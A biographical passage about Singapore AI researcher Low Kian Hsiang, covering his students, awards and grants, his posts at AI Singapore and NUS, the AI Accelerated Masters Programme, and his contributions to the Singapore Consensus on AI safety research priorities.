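MEM1 won the best paper award among 230 submissions to a workshop on multi-turn interactions at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. Zhou and colleagues then published it at ICLR 2026.

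### Students, prizes and grants

Low supervised Yao Shu's doctorate at NUS from 2017 to 2022. They published several papers on automatically choosing a neural network's design. Shu's thesis won the IMDA Excellence in Computing Prize. Shu stayed in GLOW.AI as a research fellow until June 2023, worked at Tencent for the rest of that year, and joined the Guangdong Laboratory of AI and Digital Economy in Shenzhen in January 2024.

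An earlier doctoral student, Prabhu Natarajan, worked with Low and Mohan Kankanhalli on steering surveillance cameras to keep moving targets in view, which Low's first robots had done in much the same way. Natarajan won the best PhD forum paper prize at a 2012 conference on smart cameras. Li and Liu were still Low's doctoral students when they won the UAI award. Liu had also received a Dean's Graduate Research Excellence Award in January 2026.

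Like Dai, other frequent co-authors have moved to posts elsewhere. Yehong Zhang went from NUS to Peng Cheng Laboratory in China, and Trong Nghia Hoang is now at Washington State University. Joint papers alone do not show that Low supervised their doctorates.

The group won another best paper award in July 2024 for PINNACLE, which came first among 225 submissions to an ICML workshop on AI for science. That month it also announced its largest recent grant, about S$4 million over three years for "Data-Centric Machine Learning at Scale", which supports a visiting professorship with Koh.

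In February 2025 the group won about S$2.9 million over three years from AI Singapore, which had already helped to fund both papers on model rewards. The new project treats questions about large AI models as inverse problems, working back from an observed result to what produced it. An Amazon Research Award followed in May 2026 for a proposal on AI agents called "Self-Configurable Agentic Learning via Co-optimization". The announcement did not include the amount.

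## Leadership at AI Singapore and NUS, and the Singapore Consensus

Besides running his research group, Low has helped to manage AI Singapore, the national AI programme, since at least 2019. The government started it in 2017, and three public bodies direct it: the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the National Research Foundation, which funds research across the sciences. According to *Accelerated Masters Programme 2026* (2026), AI Singapore's guidelines for one of its scholarships, the foundation supports the programme and NUS hosts it.

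Ho Teck Hua was AI Singapore's executive chairman from its start until 30 June 2026. MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026) credits the programme under Ho with more than 300 AI projects and with training close to 500 Singaporean AI engineers. AI Singapore also develops SEA-LION, a family of open-source language models for Southeast Asian languages. Christian Wolfrum, the provost of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) and a former vice president for research at ETH Zurich, took over as executive chairman on 1 July 2026. He wants the programme to bring research and industry closer together.

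### Low's posts at AI Singapore

Low was a deputy director of AI Singapore by 2019, when it listed him under that title as co-chair of the committee organising its AI Summer School. The committee's chair, Stefan Winkler, had the same title. Low also helped to organise the 2020 school.

By January 2023 he was director of AI research. *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI*, which he and others prepared for the National Research Foundation, is dated 11 January 2023 and lists him under that title. The Singapore Conference on AI listed him under the same title almost eleven months later.

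Low is probably still director of AI research under Wolfrum. The ministry announced only a change of chairman, and his NUS Computing profile, *LOW Kian Hsiang*, still listed him in that role afterwards. The profile is weak evidence on its own because NUS Computing does not keep it fully up to date; it omits the vice-president post that Low held by April 2025.

Others lead different parts of AI Singapore's work. An undated list from NTU names Luke Ong as chief scientist, Mohan Kankanhalli as deputy executive chairman and Simon Chesterman, a law professor, as senior director of AI governance. Low's area is research, and rules for AI are therefore mainly Chesterman's.

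### The Accelerated Masters Programme

The scheme most closely linked to Low publicly is the AI Accelerated Masters Programme. The government announced it on 1 March 2024 in Smart Nation Singapore's *AI initiatives launched to uplift Singapore’s economic potential (Factsheet)* (2024) and set aside S$7 million to support 50 Singaporean students over three years. The government wanted more local researchers who could take AI research jobs in industry or compete for doctoral places.

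A research master's in Singapore traditionally takes two years. Students on the programme start the training in their final undergraduate year, so they need only one more year after their first degree. Those who go on to a doctorate at the same university can finish it in another two years.

AI Singapore (2024) offered the first intake S$2,000 a month during the undergraduate year and S$3,500 a month during the master's year, and the 2026 guidelines list the same amounts. Students also have their master's tuition paid and can get up to S$2,000 for their dissertation research. During the master's year, they receive contributions to the Central Provident Fund, Singapore's compulsory savings scheme. The main author of a paper at one of ten leading AI conferences can get up to S$8,000 for travel.

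The government's budget works out at S$140,000 per student. Two full years of monthly payments total S$66,000 (12 × S$2,000 + 12 × S$3,500), so less than half of the money goes on living costs.

Students need a nomination from their university, a grade average of at least 4.0 out of 5, and some experience of AI research, such as a year-long undergraduate project or a paper at a leading conference. Final-year students and recent graduates can join for the master's year alone. Afterwards, everyone must either start an AI-related doctorate, in Singapore or abroad, or take an AI-related job in industry.

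AI Singapore encourages each student to work on one of five themes:

- Collaborative AI covers people and AI systems working together, and transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned on one task for another.
- Trustworthy and explainable AI includes ways to build safe, fair and robust systems, and ways to test whether they are.
- Resource-efficient AI includes learning from small datasets.
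- Privacy-aware AI includes federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without sharing their raw data.
- Continuous learning AI covers systems that keep learning over time.

Some of the reasons for these choices are national. On its *AI Accelerated Masters Programme* page, AI Singapore links resource efficiency to the small datasets available in a small country, and trustworthy AI to Singapore's reputation for trust. The themes also fit Low's research on learning from few trials and on parties that train models together, but this does not show that he chose them.

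In *AI talent, knowledge to be boosted with new initiatives* (2024), a summary of television coverage in March 2024, Low's department, NUS Computing, wrote that he "leads" the programme. The government's factsheet does not mention him. The two sources are compatible because the government launched and paid for the programme, the universities nominate and teach the students, and AI Singapore, where Low directs research, chooses among the nominees. This evidence does not support crediting him with the idea or the budget.

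It is also too early to judge the results. Nominations for the August 2026 intake closed on 8 July, in the third year of the government's target, but AI Singapore's page does not include the number of students admitted so far.

The same factsheet announced the AI Visiting Professorship, from which Low benefits as a researcher. The government planned a first group of five visiting professors. Each must spend at least 20% of their time on the collaboration and have a partner in Singapore. Low is the Singapore partner in his project with Pang Wei Koh.

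### Posts at NUS

As Associate Vice President (Artificial Intelligence), Low works in the office of the deputy president for research and technology at the National University of Singapore. The university says his duties are to help recruit academics, engineers and students in AI, help set up an AI Academy, and contribute to research strategies for AI and for Smart Nation, the government's plan for using digital technology.

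Low probably took up the post between the second half of 2024 and early 2025, although NUS does not give the date. The post is missing from his SCAI biography of December 2023 but appears in the one dated 26 April 2025. The later biography uses the future tense for his duties, as if he had just been appointed. It also describes a prize from July 2024 as his most recent and omits the teaching award he won in February 2025.

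The university's leadership directory still has the same text, in the future tense, so it does not show whether the AI Academy has opened or what Low has done for it.

He is also deputy director of the NUS Artificial Intelligence Institute. The institute dates its founding to 25 March 2024, so he must have taken the post between then and April 2025. It brings together AI researchers from across the university to work on basic methods, uses in fields such as healthcare and finance, and AI's effects on society.

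Under *Leadership*, the institute lists Low directly below its director, Kankanhalli, with whom he worked on surveillance cameras more than a decade earlier. Both also hold senior posts at AI Singapore. The overlap exists partly because NUS hosts the national programme. The university's list of doctoral supervisors places Low's AI Singapore post in the same office as his vice-president post.

### The Singapore Consensus

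Low took part in the Singapore Conference on AI in December 2023 and April 2025. The 2025 meeting was about AI safety and led to a report on which technical problems researchers should work on first.

A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, drafted *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), basing it on the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending the conference, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it over several rounds of comments. The participants came from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society.

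The report sorts research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a system after its release and stepping in when something goes wrong. Together they are meant to provide several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. The report leaves out research on AI policy.

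A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition that July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse of AI, a fourth area of research. It had been part of control in 2025, but they gave it more weight because incidents were increasing and attempts to prevent harm were not enough.

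A companion report to the new edition sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping a record of what it does, and making sure people can stop it.

Low contributed to both editions, but he was not on the 2025 planning committee, the 2026 steering committee, or either team of writing coordinators. Both contributor lists place him under NUS, while William Tjhi is listed under AI Singapore in 2025 and Leslie Teo in 2026. Two of Low's senior colleagues at AI Singapore had larger roles. Ong helped plan the first edition, and Ong and Kankanhalli were both on the steering committee for the second.

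Low's listing as a contributor shows that he took part, but it is little evidence of his opinions. According to a note in the 2025 report, contributors gave their views "in their individual capacities", and these "do not necessarily reflect those of their affiliated organisations". Low's participation therefore does not commit NUS or AI Singapore to anything in the report. It also does not commit Low to every sentence, because Song and colleagues sought broad agreement among the participants, not unanimity.

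Some of the 2026 priorities are close to his group's research. They include removing dangerous knowledge from models, filtering training data, and marking AI-generated content so that people can identify it. His group works on unlearning, data selection and watermarks, though often for other purposes, such as tracing which provider's data a text draws on. Many other researchers work on these subjects, so the similarity is not evidence that he proposed the priorities.

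### What Low has said about AI

The 2023 report for the National Research Foundation is better evidence of Low's views on policy. He was one of only eight researchers on the study team, led by Yew-Soon Ong of NTU, and the foundation attributes the report's opinions to that team in a disclaimer. Low may not have agreed equally with all of these joint opinions.

The team spent more than a year, from August 2021 to January 2023, working out which kinds of AI research Singapore should support in the long term. It chose four:

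- Responsible AI keeps people answerable for how they use AI and builds systems around human values.
- Sustainable AI makes progress with less data and computing power.
- Rationalizable AI behaves in ways that people can explain as they would explain a person's behaviour.
- Synergistic AI combines specialised AI components with each other and with human abilities.

For the short term, Singapore's National Research Foundation recommended large investments in computing power to attract researchers who wanted to run large experiments. But it was concerned that people could not understand how the largest models reached their results. In the long term, it wanted basic research towards models that need much less computing power and are safe, resilient and easier to explain. It also recommended judging research by its real-world effects as well as by publications, and teaching schoolchildren about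 the risks and opportunities of AI.

In March 2024, the government announced up to S$500 million for high-performance computing, in line with the short-term advice. It cited the growing demand for AI chips and did not mention the study, so the team's influence on the decision is unclear.

Low's television appearance that month is the closest thing to a public statement of his own on trust in AI. According to his department's summary, the master's programme emphasises reliability and energy-efficient AI. This is the summary's wording, not a quotation from Low, and it describes the programme's priorities rather than his views on how serious the risks of AI are or what governments should do about them.

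His other recent talks have mostly been about his research. On 28 May 2025, he spoke about data-centric AI for large language models at the Seoul Forum, organised by the newspaper *Seoul Economic Daily*. He gave a talk with the same title at a Chicago workshop on data sharing that August and at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026. In July 2026, his group worked with the trading firm Jane Street to organise a meeting in Seoul on self-improving AI agents, for which more than 600 people registered.

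Low also co-hosted an AI Singapore symposium called "The Right to Work, Learn, Own & Choose" with Chesterman, who moderated it.
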